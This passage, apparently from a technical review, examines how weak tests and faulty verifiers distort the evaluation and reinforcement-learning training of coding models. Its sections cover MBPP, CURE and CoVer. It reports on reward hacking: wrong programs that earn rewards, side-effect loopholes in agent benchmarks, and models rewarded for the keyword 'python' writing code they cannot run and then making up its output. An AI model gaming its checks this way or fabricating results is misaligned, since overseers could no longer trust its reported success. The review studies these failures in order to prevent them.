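| *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), 2,265 SWE-Gym tasks | Tasks whose tests reject some correct patch | 48% |

The first two rows estimate q. The others count tasks with a flaw that someone could find by looking, whether or not a model would run into it. In the SWE-Gym audit, for example, two models looked for tests that might be too strict, then wrote a patch that followed the description but failed the test. So a task counts as flawed even if most correct patches pass.

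Tests may also check that the requested change happened without checking that nothing else changed. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) reports this gap in two benchmarks for agents that operate software. In one task, the agent requests money from colleagues who haven't paid for dinner, and a run that sent one of the requests twice still passed. Changing the check to count the requests fixed this. Abrich chose the errors after reading the checking code, so the results show that such errors can pass but not how often agents make them. A patch that fixes a bug but breaks something untested nearby could pass for the same reason.

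### Proofs in place of tests

Amrollahi and colleagues recommend machine-checked proofs, which cover every input instead of a sample. Each task has a formal specification, with a precondition that defines the allowed inputs and a postcondition that defines what must be true of the output. The model writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A small, trusted checker then verifies each step of the proof.

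They tried this on two existing benchmarks in Lean 4, a language for writing programs and proofs. Each model wrote one program per task. If it compiled and passed the task's tests, the model got up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and then up to 50 to prove it wrong:

| Outcome | Claude Opus 4.6, Verina | Claude Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, Verina | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't compile | 37 | 32 | 45 | 57 |
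| Failed a test | 10 | 61 | 8 | 52 |
| Proved correct | 29 | 1 | 35 | 1 |
| Proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the tests, nothing proved | 113 | 59 | 101 | 43 |

The paper treats the last row as the gap between tests and proof. That gap may reflect the models' skill at writing proofs more than the quality of the tests, since no program that passed the tests was proved wrong. Both models are also well behind today's best, which would probably prove more. Requiring proofs has a drawback in a benchmark for a small model trained on its own tests. A correct program without a proof scores the same as a wrong one, so the score could change because the model got better or worse at writing proofs.

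A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, so a wrong program can pass if the specification is too weak. Suppose the specification for Task 11 requires that, when the input has two or more copies of the given character, the output has at least two fewer and keeps all the other characters in order. A program that deletes every occurrence satisfies this, and a proof would certify it for all inputs. Changing "at least two" to "exactly two" excludes that program but still allows one that removes the first two occurrences, which turns "banana" into "bnna" instead of "bnan". To exclude that program as well, the specification must define which copies to remove.

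It can leave out other things too. Amrollahi and colleagues cite a bug in Java's binary search that went unnoticed for nearly a decade, in which the sum of two large positions could exceed the largest number the variable could hold. A proof that treats whole numbers as unlimited would also miss it. And if a model writes its own specifications during training, they could drift just as its tests could. Checking each specification against a few wrong programs, as one would check a set of tests, is a sensible precaution.

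### Matching the benchmark to the question

No single benchmark here has recent problems, low error rates in both directions and enough problems to detect a small change. The choice depends on what the evaluator wants to find out:

| Question | Reasonable choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Did training damage basic programming? | HumanEval+ and MBPP+ | Old problems, little room for strong models |
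| Did the model improve on problems it can't have memorised? | LiveCodeBench, limited to dates after all the training data | Tests miss many wrong programs, especially on hard problems |
| Does the trained model write more programs that only look correct? | CodeContests+ with CodeHacker's added tests | Public problems that the model may have seen |
| Did a strong model improve? | OJBench, ICPC-Eval or AetherCode | Small models may solve too few problems to show a change |
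| Does the gain carry over to real codebases? | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Needs a person to read some of the passing patches |
| Is a program right on every allowed input? | Verina or VeriBench | Also measures skill at writing proofs |

For a small model trained on its own tests, combining the options in the second and third rows seems best. LiveCodeBench guards against memorized solutions, and the stronger tests guard against false passes. HardTests could replace CodeContests+, unless the model was trained on HardTests problems. He et al. removed LiveCodeBench's problems from HardTests, so a model trained on it can still be evaluated on LiveCodeBench.

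Harder problems can make a benchmark's score less trustworthy if the tests don't improve too. Suppose the tests accept 10% of wrong programs and reject no correct ones. If a model writes correct programs 80% of the time, only 2% of its passing programs are wrong. On harder problems with equally strong tests, where it writes correct programs 5% of the time, its score is 14.5%, and 66% of its passing programs are wrong. In practice, tests are often weaker on hard problems, because a convincing wrong solution may fail only on a large or unusual input that is hard to construct.

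A low score makes it easier to check the passing programs by hand. A model that scores 17% on ICPC-Eval's 118 problems has about 20 passing programs, few enough for an experienced contest programmer to read them all.

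## What happens when weak human tests supply the training reward

A false pass during training earns a reward, so a model might learn to write more programs like it, whereas in an evaluation it only makes the score misleading. Zhang tested this by training small models on the same MBPP tasks with two rewards, one from the original tests and one from the extra tests in MBPP+. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* had called for an experiment of this kind. The tests stayed fixed and no model wrote any of them during training, so the results show the effect of weak tests alone.

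### One set of tasks, two rewards

Each run trained a model with GRPO for 400 steps on 250 MBPP tasks, sampling programs in groups of 8. In half of the runs, a program earned the reward by passing the task's original tests (3.1 per task on average). In the other half, it had to pass the extra tests (105.4 per task on average), and the original tests didn't count. Everything else was the same, and each reward had five runs with different random seeds. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. Zhang later repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B.

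He evaluated the trained models on 292 held-out tasks, 128 from MBPP and all 164 from HumanEval. Each model wrote eight programs per task, and those that passed the extra tests counted as correct.

Zhang preregistered the main analyses, fixing the questions, methods and thresholds before he had the data. For example, he would treat the weak tests as harmless on average if they lowered performance on the held-out tasks by less than 1.5 points. He labels the other findings exploratory. They are weaker evidence because someone who chooses an analysis after seeing the data can find a pattern that is due only to chance.

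### What GRPO does with a false pass

Suppose a model writes 8 programs for Task 11. Three delete every occurrence of the character, and five crash. The original tests accept the first three, so the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each false pass gets an advantage of

```
(1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29
```

and each failure gets −0.77. Training therefore makes the wrong program more likely.

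If one of the three passing programs were correct, extra tests that catch the other two would change the advantages as follows:

| Programs in the group | Original tests as reward | Extra tests as reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 correct program | +1.29 | +2.65 |
| 2 false passes | +1.29 each | −0.38 each |
| 5 failures | −0.77 each | −0.38 each |

In the first example, no program is correct, so the extra tests would reject all eight and every advantage would be zero. Training would no longer reward the program that wrongly passed, but wouldn't discourage it.

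Zhang counted every program that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This section calls each of these an apparent false pass, because some of the programs are correct and the extra tests are wrong. In the Qwen runs, 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program had only apparent false passes among their passing programs. The share was just under 14% for the other two models.

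### Results for the main model

| Finding for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Result | Preregistered? |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out advantage of training on the extra tests | 0.20 points, upper bound 0.75 | Yes |
| Apparent false passes among rewarded programs, first and last quarter of training | 14.5% and 15.2% | Yes |
| Rank correlation between a check before training and apparent false passes during it | 0.80 | Yes |
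| Additional training reward from using the original tests | 8.37 points | No |
| Apparent false passes confirmed as wrong code | 47.57%, interval 36.4% to 60.5% | No |

The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but made little difference to the held-out score. Zhang calculated the upper bound on the held-out gap in six ways and got 0.70 to 1.07 points, all below his threshold of 1.5.

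That threshold is generous, though, because training improved the models by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+. The experiment can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of the overall gain. For the Llama model, the upper bound on the MBPP tasks alone was above 1.5 points.

The extra tests are also an imperfect reward. They reject some correct programs, which may have hurt the performance of the models trained on them. A perfect reward might have beaten the original tests by more.

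Apparent false passes made up 8.82% of all programs the Qwen models wrote in training with the original tests. (The paper once calls this a share of the rewarded programs, but that share was about 15%.) In the classification described earlier, Zhang confirmed just under half of the apparent false passes as wrong, so about 4% of all the programs were wrong but earned the full reward.

He had first planned to check only a sample, but two trial checks failed. In the first, 8 of 24 verdicts depended on faults in the tests. In the second, closer inspection overturned 6 of 20 verdicts that a program was wrong. Classifying every program removed the sampling problem, but people still had to decide what some vague task descriptions meant.

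The main training results held for the other two models:

| Measure | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the check before training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Apparent false passes confirmed as wrong | 48% | 45% | 63% |
| Held-out advantage of the extra tests on weakly tested tasks | +1.60 points | −1.39 points | positive but uncertain |

The Llama figure of 63% was checked the least, and 9.3% of the code extracted from that model's failures wasn't valid Python. The last row is exploratory and covers held-out MBPP tasks whose original tests had accepted wrong-looking programs. For Qwen, the weak reward seemed to do harm specifically on these tasks. But this is poor evidence of harm, because five of the 47 tasks accounted for 60% of the difference and DeepSeek showed the opposite result.

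### Finding the weak tests before training

Before training, each model wrote 16 programs per task, and Zhang ran them on the original tests and the extra ones. A task's leakiness is the share of programs that fail the extra tests among those that pass the original ones. If 12 of the 16 pass the original tests and 3 of those 12 fail the extra tests, the leakiness is 0.25.

Leakier tasks tended to have a larger share of apparent false passes during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80, or 0.79 after Zhang controlled for difficulty. In another preregistered comparison, he split the 250 training tasks into 77 that the check had flagged and 173 that it hadn't. Apparent false passes made up 45.9% of rewarded programs on the flagged tasks and 2.1% on the others. Eighteen tasks accounted for about half of the apparent false passes, so repairing the tests for a few tasks could remove much of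 the problem.

A leakiness of zero is less informative, especially on hard tasks where few programs pass. If only four programs pass the original tests and none fails the extra tests, the true leakiness could still be as high as 0.60. Programs written during training later exposed apparent false passes on 74 tasks that the check had marked clean. The check also needs a stronger set of tests to compare against, which most new training problems don't have.

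Another way to look for weak tests is to write wrong programs on purpose. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies this technique, called fuzzing, to the software that decides rewards. The programs include ones that hard-code the answers to the visible tests, print the expected answer instead of returning it, or mishandle an edge case. Ray runs each program through a deliberately faulty verifier and a stricter one. A program that only the faulty verifier accepts points to a flaw that needs fixing.

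On the code tasks, the faulty verifier accepted 55.7% of the wrong programs, and the strict one accepted none. Two changes accounted for most of the improvement. In a run with 100 wrong programs, refusing to count printed output as an answer cut the number accepted from 55 to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero. In a small study modelled on HumanEval, the faulty verifier accepted all 16 wrong programs. These rates are weak evidence about real training rewards, because Ray designed the faults, the wrong programs and the fixes together, and used simple search procedures instead of training a language model.

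Sampling from the model shows which weaknesses in the tests its current mistakes would trigger, while fuzzing can find weaknesses that the model hasn't reached yet but might after more training.

### Did training teach new errors?

Zhang concludes that training rewarded mistakes the models already made and didn't teach them new ones. Several pieces of evidence support this conclusion, though this part of the analysis was exploratory.

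Apparent false passes stayed about the same share of the rewarded programs for Qwen and Llama, and became a slightly smaller share for DeepSeek. That share should have grown if the models had been learning to exploit weak tests. The wrong programs also didn't converge on a trick. All 55 programs confirmed as wrong on the balanced-brackets task were different, and a search for signs of deliberate cheating found none.

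He also checked whether the untrained models made the same mistakes. For 11 tasks with many apparent false passes, he collected new programs from the three untrained models and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On 9 of the 11 tasks, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as among the trained models' apparent false passes. The count drops to 7 when the three models' programs are pooled.

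This shows that the errors existed before training, but not that training left their frequency unchanged. There may be only a few ways to pass a task's original tests and fail its extra ones. On Task 11, for example, most such programs probably delete every occurrence, whether the model writes one or fifty of them in a hundred attempts. The evidence about frequency is the steady share of false passes among passing programs, and even if that share stays the same, the number of false passes rises when more programs pass overall.

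Zhang ran a preregistered continuation to see whether growth would appear later. It used new 800-step runs of the DeepSeek and Llama models, with three seeds per reward. He measured how often all the passing programs in a group were apparent false passes. The trend was almost exactly zero for both models. For DeepSeek, the statistical test could reliably have detected a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps, or about 3.4 points over the whole run. The test was less sensitive for Llama and would have missed a rise of 4 points about 63% of the time.

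Even 800 steps gave a model little opportunity to learn a task's particular weakness. The paper's counts imply that a 400-step run produced 6,400 programs, or 800 groups of 8, so each of the 250 tasks came up only about three times, and about six times in the longer runs. The continuation to 800 steps also used the same 250 tasks, so it can't show what would happen on others. Zhang limits his conclusions to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short tasks and runs of this length.

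### Random errors and persistent errors

Several studies have found that reinforcement learning still works well with a faulty reward, but they mostly used random errors. Suppose a verifier checks Task 11 correctly, except that 10% of its verdicts are reversed at random. The program that deletes every occurrence of the character then earns a reward about one time in ten, and over many attempts training still discourages it. MBPP's original tests reward that program every time, so training on them doesn't discourage it.

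Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with random errors. In their main experiment, they reversed the results of a whole group of programs with probability p and drew again each time the task came up. Reversing every reward in a group changes the sign of every advantage but not its size, so the average advantage is

```
(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A
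```

where A is the advantage without errors. With p at 0.2, the training signal is on average 60% as strong but still points the right way. The trained model's average score was within 1 point of error-free training at every error rate they tried up to 20%, and about 2 points lower at 30%. It dropped substantially at 40%. The intervals are wide, and at 20% they allow a loss of up to 2.9 points.

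How the errors are grouped also seems to matter. At a rate of 10%, reversing the results of individual programs or tests did more damage than reversing whole groups, although most of these comparisons had only one or two runs. Reversing a single program's result changes its rank within the group, so the advantages don't simply change sign as they do when a whole group is reversed.

Plesner and colleagues say that their random errors don't represent a verifier's persistent blind spots. Their evaluation couldn't have revealed such blind spots, because it treated MBPP's three tests as ground truth.

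Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when random errors should stop a model from learning. The answer depends on the sign of J (1 minus the rates of false passes and false fails). In a large group, the average advantage of correct programs exceeds that of wrong ones by

```
J / σ
```

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, training favours correct programs, and errors only slow it down. If J is zero, training has no direction, and if J is negative, the model gets worse. They tested this on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B, which solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training:

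| Wrong programs rewarded | Correct programs rejected | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results fit the predicted direction well. They don't show that a model with a noisy reward eventually catches up, because training stopped after two passes through the problems.

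The third and fourth rows have the same J, but false passes did more harm than false fails. The formula suggests this is because σ differs. When a model is right only 12.8% of the time, rewarding 70% of its wrong programs makes rewards common and varied, so σ is about 0.44 and J/σ is 0.68. Rejecting 70% of its correct programs makes rewards rare, so σ is 0.19 and J/σ is 1.56. The reward with false fails therefore separates correct programs from wrong ones more than twice as strongly.

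This theory assumes that every wrong program has the same chance of earning the reward. With weak tests, some wrong programs always pass and others never do, so a positive J is less reassuring. Suppose 10% of a model's programs for a task are correct, 20% make the same mistake and always pass, and 70% fail. J is 0.78, which looks excellent, but in Rad and colleagues' equations the most common rewarded approach gradually crowds out the others, and here that approach is the wrong one. Zhang saw no such takeover, though his runs may have been too short for one.

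### When persistent errors stop or reverse learning

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added persistent errors to a verifier on purpose. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task with answers that are easy to check exactly. The table shows the share of new problems that the trained models solved:

| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
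|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

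Persistent false fails did little damage in the format test because the model could switch to another format. Persistent false passes were much worse. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, almost every wrong answer earned the reward by about step 50. The rewards in a group were then nearly all equal, so learning stopped.

The two keywords had different effects because each came with a different habit. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of a mostly sound calculation, while one rewarded for "python" wrote code that it couldn't run and then made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the "conditional advantage", the average advantage that answers containing the keyword would get from an accurate verifier. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases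 with a negative value tended to disappear during training and did no harm.

The overall error rate didn't predict how good the final models were. One verifier accepted approximate answers both above and below the correct one. When Egashira and colleagues allowed them on only one side, the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the final models were worse, probably because the reward now pushed them towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

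These results look much worse than Zhang's, and two differences may explain why. A model that learns a keyword once can use it on every problem, while a gap in MBPP's tests usually helps with only one. Egashira and colleagues also trained for far longer. Their models had written 12,800 answers by step 50, twice as many as in one of Zhang's 400-step runs. Neither experiment shows what would happen in an intermediate case, where many coding tasks share a weakness, such as tests that never include an empty list.

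### What carries over to self-written tests

The GRPO arithmetic is the same whoever writes the tests. Zhang's check before training also partly applies when a model writes its own tests. One can run the model's programs on both its own tests and trusted tests, and see where the results differ.

His reassuring result on held-out tasks is harder to apply to self-written tests, because their expected outputs can be wrong. A weak test with the right expected output will rarely reject a correct program, so weak human tests err mostly by passing wrong programs. In the worst case, every wrong program passes, J is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. But if a model misreads Task 11 as asking it to remove every occurrence, its tests may accept the wrong program and reject the correct one. J is then −1 for these two programs, and training favours the wrong one.

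The errors of a tester that is still learning can also change. It can stop catching a mistake it used to catch, or start requiring a wrong answer that the coder has begun to give. A check from before training would then be out of date. MBPP's tests accept the same wrong programs at the end of training as at the start, which is one reason a single check predicted the false passes so well. Rad and colleagues note that error rates may drift when the model and its verifier change together. Their equations allow for this, but their experiments kept the rates fixed.

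Even a verifier that doesn't learn can become less reliable as the programs it judges change. In another experiment by Plesner and colleagues, a fixed 4-billion-parameter model read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. The reward from this judge kept rising, while the trained model's score on the real tests peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score ended at 0.869, close to the 0.884 reached when the reward came from running the tests. Each judge was used in only one training run, and the rewards came from training problems while the scores came from validation problems, so the comparison is only suggestive.

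Using a stronger model as the tester may not solve the problem if the coder is equally strong. In a separate exploratory study, Zhang asked two large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, to judge MBPP programs by reading them. He measured the chance that a judge rates a random correct program above a random apparent false pass, which is 50% for guessing. The DeepSeek model scored 89% on programs from a small model but only 62% on its own. MiMo scored only 59% on the same DeepSeek programs, so favouritism doesn't seem to explain the drop. The strong model's mistakes may be harder for any reader to spot. Writing a test is a different task from judging a program, but a tester could well have the same difficulty.

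Mixing in some trusted rewards might limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used an accurate verifier once every 10 steps, the models that would have stopped improving mostly recovered. The "python" model still collapsed at that rate and needed the accurate verifier every second step. In most cases, the models kept using whatever triggered the false reward and learned to combine it with correct answers. The faulty verifier still accepted nearly everything, so its reward didn't measure whether the models' answers were improving.

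## What happens when weak human tests are used to grade generated tests

Zhang's experiment used weak human tests only to determine which programs to reward. CURE also uses them to determine which generated tests to reward, so an incorrect program that passes the human tests can distort the training of both the tester and the coder.

CURE trains a model without reference solutions. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and CURE runs every program on the generated tests and on the problem's human-written tests. CURE labels a program correct if it passes all the human-written tests, then grades each generated test by how well its pass/fail results match those labels.

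### What μ measures

The grade comes from μ, the measure of test quality that Wang and colleagues derived:

```
μ = p_u (1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u) p_00
```

As before, p_u is the share of tests that are correct, p_01 is the probability that an incorrect program passes a correct test, and p_00 is the probability that it passes an incorrect test.

The formula comes from comparing a correct program with a wrong one by the number of generated tests each passes. If the correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one, each test changes its lead in one of these ways:

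| Test | Result for the wrong program | Probability | Change in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | fail | p_u (1 − p_01) | +1 |
| Right | pass | p_u p_01 | 0 |
| Wrong | pass | (1 − p_u) p_00 | −1 |
| Wrong | fail | (1 − p_u)(1 − p_00) | 0 |

Each test changes the lead by μ on average, so after m tests the lead averages mμ, while its random variation grows only with the square root of m. More tests therefore help only if μ is positive. If μ is zero, the ranking approaches a random one.

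In the earlier example, where μ is 0.38, 16 tests rank the correct program first more than 99% of the time. The paper's general lower bound on that probability, 1 − exp(−μ²m/8), is only 25% in the same case.

These calculations assume that the tests are independent, but a model often writes similar tests. The average can also hide a common mistake. Suppose 80% of the tests for Task 11 are right, but only 10% of those catch the program that deletes every occurrence, and all the wrong tests expect that program's output. For that program, μ is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 1, or −0.12, even if μ is well above zero for most other wrong programs.

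### How one false pass changes the reward

CURE estimates each test's contribution to μ from the labels. The resulting reward is simple:

```
if the test passes every program labelled correct:
    reward = number of programs labelled wrong that fail it
otherwise:
    reward = −(number of programs labelled wrong that pass it)
```

This follows the paper's explanation of its reward. The equation in both the main text and the appendix multiplies over all the programs instead of only those labelled correct. As printed, it could never give a positive reward, because a single program labelled wrong would make the product zero.

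Suppose the model writes four programs for Task 11. Two are correct, one deletes every occurrence of the character, and one removes only the first. MBPP's tests reject the last program but accept the other three, so the program that deletes everything gets the label "correct". Here are the rewards for four possible tests:

| Generated test | Correct programs | Deletes every occurrence | Removes the first only | Reward with true labels | Reward with MBPP's labels |
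|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "banana", "a" gives "bnan" | pass | fail | fail | 2 | 0 |
| "noon", "n" gives "oo" | pass | pass | fail | 1 | 1 |
| "abc", "z" gives "abc" | pass | pass | pass | 0 | 0 |
| "banana", "a" gives "bnn" (wrong) | fail | pass | fail | −1 | 0 |

With true labels, the "bnan" test gets the highest reward because it catches both wrong programs. With MBPP's labels, it appears to reject a correct program, so it gets no reward, like the test whose expected output is wrong. The more permissive "noon" test gets the highest reward instead. If these four tests form a group in GRPO, the advantage of the "bnan" test falls from +1.34 to −0.58, and the advantage of the "noon" test rises from +0.45 to +1.73. Training would then make the model less likely to write the one test that exposes the mistake.

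Weak labels push CURE's tester towards tests that accept whatever the human tests accept, including the same wrong programs. The tester still has no incentive to write completely empty tests, because the "abc" test, which every program passes, earns no reward under either set of labels.

This result is derived from CURE's formula rather than measured. CURE also trained on 4,500 CodeContests problems, not on MBPP. False passes probably occurred there too, since Shi and colleagues found that CodeContests' tests also accept many wrong programs.

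A single false pass among the 16 programs removes the whole reward from a test that catches it. Zhang confirmed about 4% of a small model's programs on MBPP as false passes. If false passes occurred at that rate and were spread evenly, 48% of problems would have at least one among 16 programs. In Zhang's data, the false passes were concentrated in a few tasks, so fewer problems would be affected, but those would be affected most of the time.

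False fails do less harm here. If the human tests wrongly reject a correct program, a good test still passes the remaining correct programs and earns credit for each wrong program it catches. But if no program for a problem is labeled "correct", then under the rule above, any test that every program fails would earn the maximum, even if the test is wrong, unless the software skips such problems.

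To measure the effect of weak labels, one could train CURE twice on the same problems, labelling programs with the original tests in one run and much stronger tests in the other. Running both trained testers on programs known to be wrong would then show which one catches more mistakes. Zhang made this kind of comparison for the coder's reward, but CURE's paper doesn't include one for the tester's reward.

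### What CURE measured

Wang and colleagues did compare their reward with a simpler one, which gives a test 1 if every program labelled correct passes it and 0 otherwise. After 100 training steps with a 14B model, the error rates were:

| Error | CURE's reward | Simpler reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong program passes a right test (p_01) | 36.5% | 42.2% |
| Wrong program passes a wrong test (p_00) | 9.1% | 14.7% |

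If 70% of the tests were correct in both cases, these rates would make μ 0.42 with CURE's reward and 0.36 with the simpler one. CURE's reward therefore seems to help, although with it, correct tests still let through more than a third of the wrong programs. The true p_01 may be higher. If the measurement used the benchmark's own tests to identify wrong programs, it left out the wrong programs that passed those tests, which are probably the hardest to catch.

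The main results for the 7B model, before and after 350 steps of training, were:

| Measure | MBPP before | MBPP after | CodeForces before | CodeForces after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program per problem | 66.3% | 70.2% | 5.4% | 8.2% |
| Test accuracy | 35.8% | 79.4% | 18.9% | 45.6% |
| Best of 16 programs, chosen by 16 generated tests | 79.4% | 84.6% | 8.9% | 16.1% |

The coder gained 3.9 points on MBPP and 2.8 on CodeForces. The CodeForces gain is much larger relative to the starting score, with about 50% more problems solved.

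Either gain could come entirely from a rise in f, the share of wrong programs that pass, though there is no particular evidence that f rose. On MBPP, a rise from 15% to 25% would account for the whole gain. On CodeForces, a rise from 0% to 3% would be enough, because nearly all the model's programs are wrong.

### Why test accuracy can mislead

Test accuracy more than doubled on MBPP, but it measures only whether a reference solution passes the generated tests. It therefore estimates p_u and gives no information about p_01. If a tester wrote only tests like one that expects "abc" for the inputs "abc" and "z", its test accuracy would be 100%, but every wrong program would pass too, so μ would be zero.

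CURE's prompt may even encourage easy tests. It asks for tests that distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones, but suggests starting with an input the model can reliably handle and changing the input if the answer is uncertain. The paper prints several tests by its trained 14B model. These three have the right expected output, but each lets through a wrong program that is easy to imagine:

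| Problem | Generated test | Wrong program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Split a list into three consecutive parts so that the sum of their first numbers is as small as possible | 2 3 4 1 gives 6 | Adds the three smallest numbers in the list |
| Count the devices tested, if testing a charged device drains all later ones by 1 | 1 0 2 0 3 gives 3 | Counts the charged devices and ignores the drain |
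| Count all occurrences of the numbers that are tied for most frequent | 1 2 2 3 3 3 4 4 4 4 gives 4 | Returns the highest frequency, ignoring ties |

For the last two problems, the example in the problem statement would have caught the mistake. Three tests are too few to establish a rate, but they show that a correct test can add nothing to the examples the model already has.

The best-of-16 scores are better evidence of how well the tests catch errors, because choosing a good program requires tests that reject bad ones. On MBPP, choosing with generated tests added 13.1 points before training and 14.4 after, a small change compared with the 43.6-point rise in test accuracy. On CodeForces, the gain rose from 3.5 to 7.9 points. Each best-of-16 score comes from a single run.

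MBPP may also understate how useful generated tests are. If a generated test helps select a correct program over an incorrect one that MBPP's own tests also accept, the MBPP score doesn't change.

Test accuracy also depends on the reference solutions. MBPP's solution for counting positive numbers also counts zeros, so a correct test with a zero in its input would be marked inaccurate. For CodeForces, the reference solutions were programs written by another model, QwQ-32B, and these programs had passed all the benchmark's tests. If one of them was incorrect but passed anyway, a generated test that expected its wrong output would be marked accurate.

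### What the original MBPP leaves open

CURE's MBPP scores use the original tests, rewritten so that programs read their input as text and print the output. The scores therefore can't show how many of the additional passing programs are correct, or whether the tester learned to catch mistakes that MBPP's tests miss.

In *Code-A1*, Wang and colleagues, a different group from CURE's, later scored CURE's trained models with EvalPlus's extended tests. The 7B model got 76.6% on HumanEval+ and 69.9% on MBPP+. The paper doesn't report scores for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model under the same conditions, so these results don't show how much CURE's training improved it. Subtracting the MBPP+ score from CURE's 70.2% on MBPP wouldn't give the share of false passes either, because the tasks and the input format differ.

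The question matters more when the trained tester's tests are used as a reward. CURE trained a 14B coder for 150 steps on tests from its trained 4B model, without human tests, and the gains were comparable to those from training on human tests. Good generated tests would produce this result, but so could tests that had inherited the human tests' blind spots, if the benchmark shared them.

### CoVer's reward for informative tests

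In *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, Nunez and Najafirad (2026) present CoVer, which also trains one model as both coder and tester. It addresses what they call "permissiveness collapse", in which a tester learns to write trivial tests because its reward depends on how many programs pass them.

CoVer gives each program a grade y, the share of human tests that it passes. A generated test then earns

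```
I(results; y)   if the programs that pass tend to have higher grades
0               otherwise
```

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much a program's result on the test reveals about its grade. It is zero for a test that every program passes or every program fails. In one of the paper's examples, 8 of 16 programs are correct. A test that all 8 correct programs pass and 7 of the 8 incorrect ones fail earns 0.685. A test that all 16 pass earns nothing, even though its expected output is right.

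The grades are fractions because, early in training, few programs pass every human test. If CoVer labelled programs only as correct or wrong, almost all would be labelled wrong, and no test could score highly.

But CoVer still depends on the human tests. Applied to the four programs for Task 11, its reward would be:

| Generated test | Reward with true grades | Reward with MBPP's grades |
|---|---|---|
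| "banana", "a" gives "bnan" | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| "noon", "n" gives "oo" | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| "abc", "z" gives "abc" | 0 | 0 |
| "banana", "a" gives "bnn" (wrong) | 0 | 0.08 |

True grades here are 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. The "bnan" test keeps some of its reward, an improvement on CURE, but the more permissive test still earns more. The wrong test also earns a little, because the only program that passes it has a perfect grade from MBPP.

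Using fractions with only 16 programs has another drawback. If every program had a different grade, the grade would identify the program and so predict its result on any test. All tests with the same number of passes would then earn the same reward, as long as the passing programs had higher grades on average. In the paper's example, the reward of 0.685 is already the maximum for a test that 9 of 16 programs pass, even though one of the nine is wrong.

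CoVer also removes near-copies among the tests. It samples 32 tests and keeps 16, giving low priority to any that repeat another test's input or pass and fail the same programs. For example, two tests of a Fibonacci program checked different terms but rejected the same 2 of 16 programs, so CoVer kept one. Across five benchmarks, this selection raised the coder's average score by 1.7 points.

Nunez and Najafirad used the same five benchmarks as CURE, including 221 tasks from its converted version of the original MBPP, and no extended tests. The 7B results were:

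| System | MBPP | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 66.3% | 30.2% |
| CURE | 70.2% | 34.5% |
| CoVer | 72.4% | 35.9% |
| CoVer, second training run | 70.6% | 35.3% |
| CoVer with a simpler test reward | 69.3% | 33.9% |
| CoVer training the coder only | 67.7% | 33.5% |

CoVer's lead over CURE on MBPP almost disappeared in the second run. The comparison is also inexact, because the CURE scores match those in the CURE paper, which used 500 CodeForces problems, while CoVer used 467.

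The simpler reward did worse than CoVer's, but the paper doesn't show that the tests became trivial, so this is only indirect evidence of permissiveness collapse. The paper also defines the simpler reward in two ways. In the main text, a test earns 1 if all correct programs pass it, while in the appendix it earns the share of all programs that pass it. Only the second definition directly rewards a test for accepting wrong programs. Under both definitions, the coder's reward came from human tests, so trivial generated tests couldn't have inflated it.

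In a separate, more direct check of the trained tester, 86.8% of the programs that passed all 16 generated tests also passed the benchmark's tests, compared with 4.2% of those that passed three or fewer. One program that passed all 16 had a bug where changing a list also changed its copy, and vice versa. No generated test copied a list, changed one version and then read the other, but four of the eight human tests caught the bug. Human tests can therefore catch errors that generated tests miss, and CoVer needs at least one human test for every training problem.

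### Using a reference solution instead

Code-A1 and UTRL grade generated tests with a reference solution, so a false pass on the human tests can't mislabel a program. The four systems also differ in how their developers evaluated the coder:

| System | What generated tests are graded against | Benchmarks for the coder | Extended EvalPlus tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
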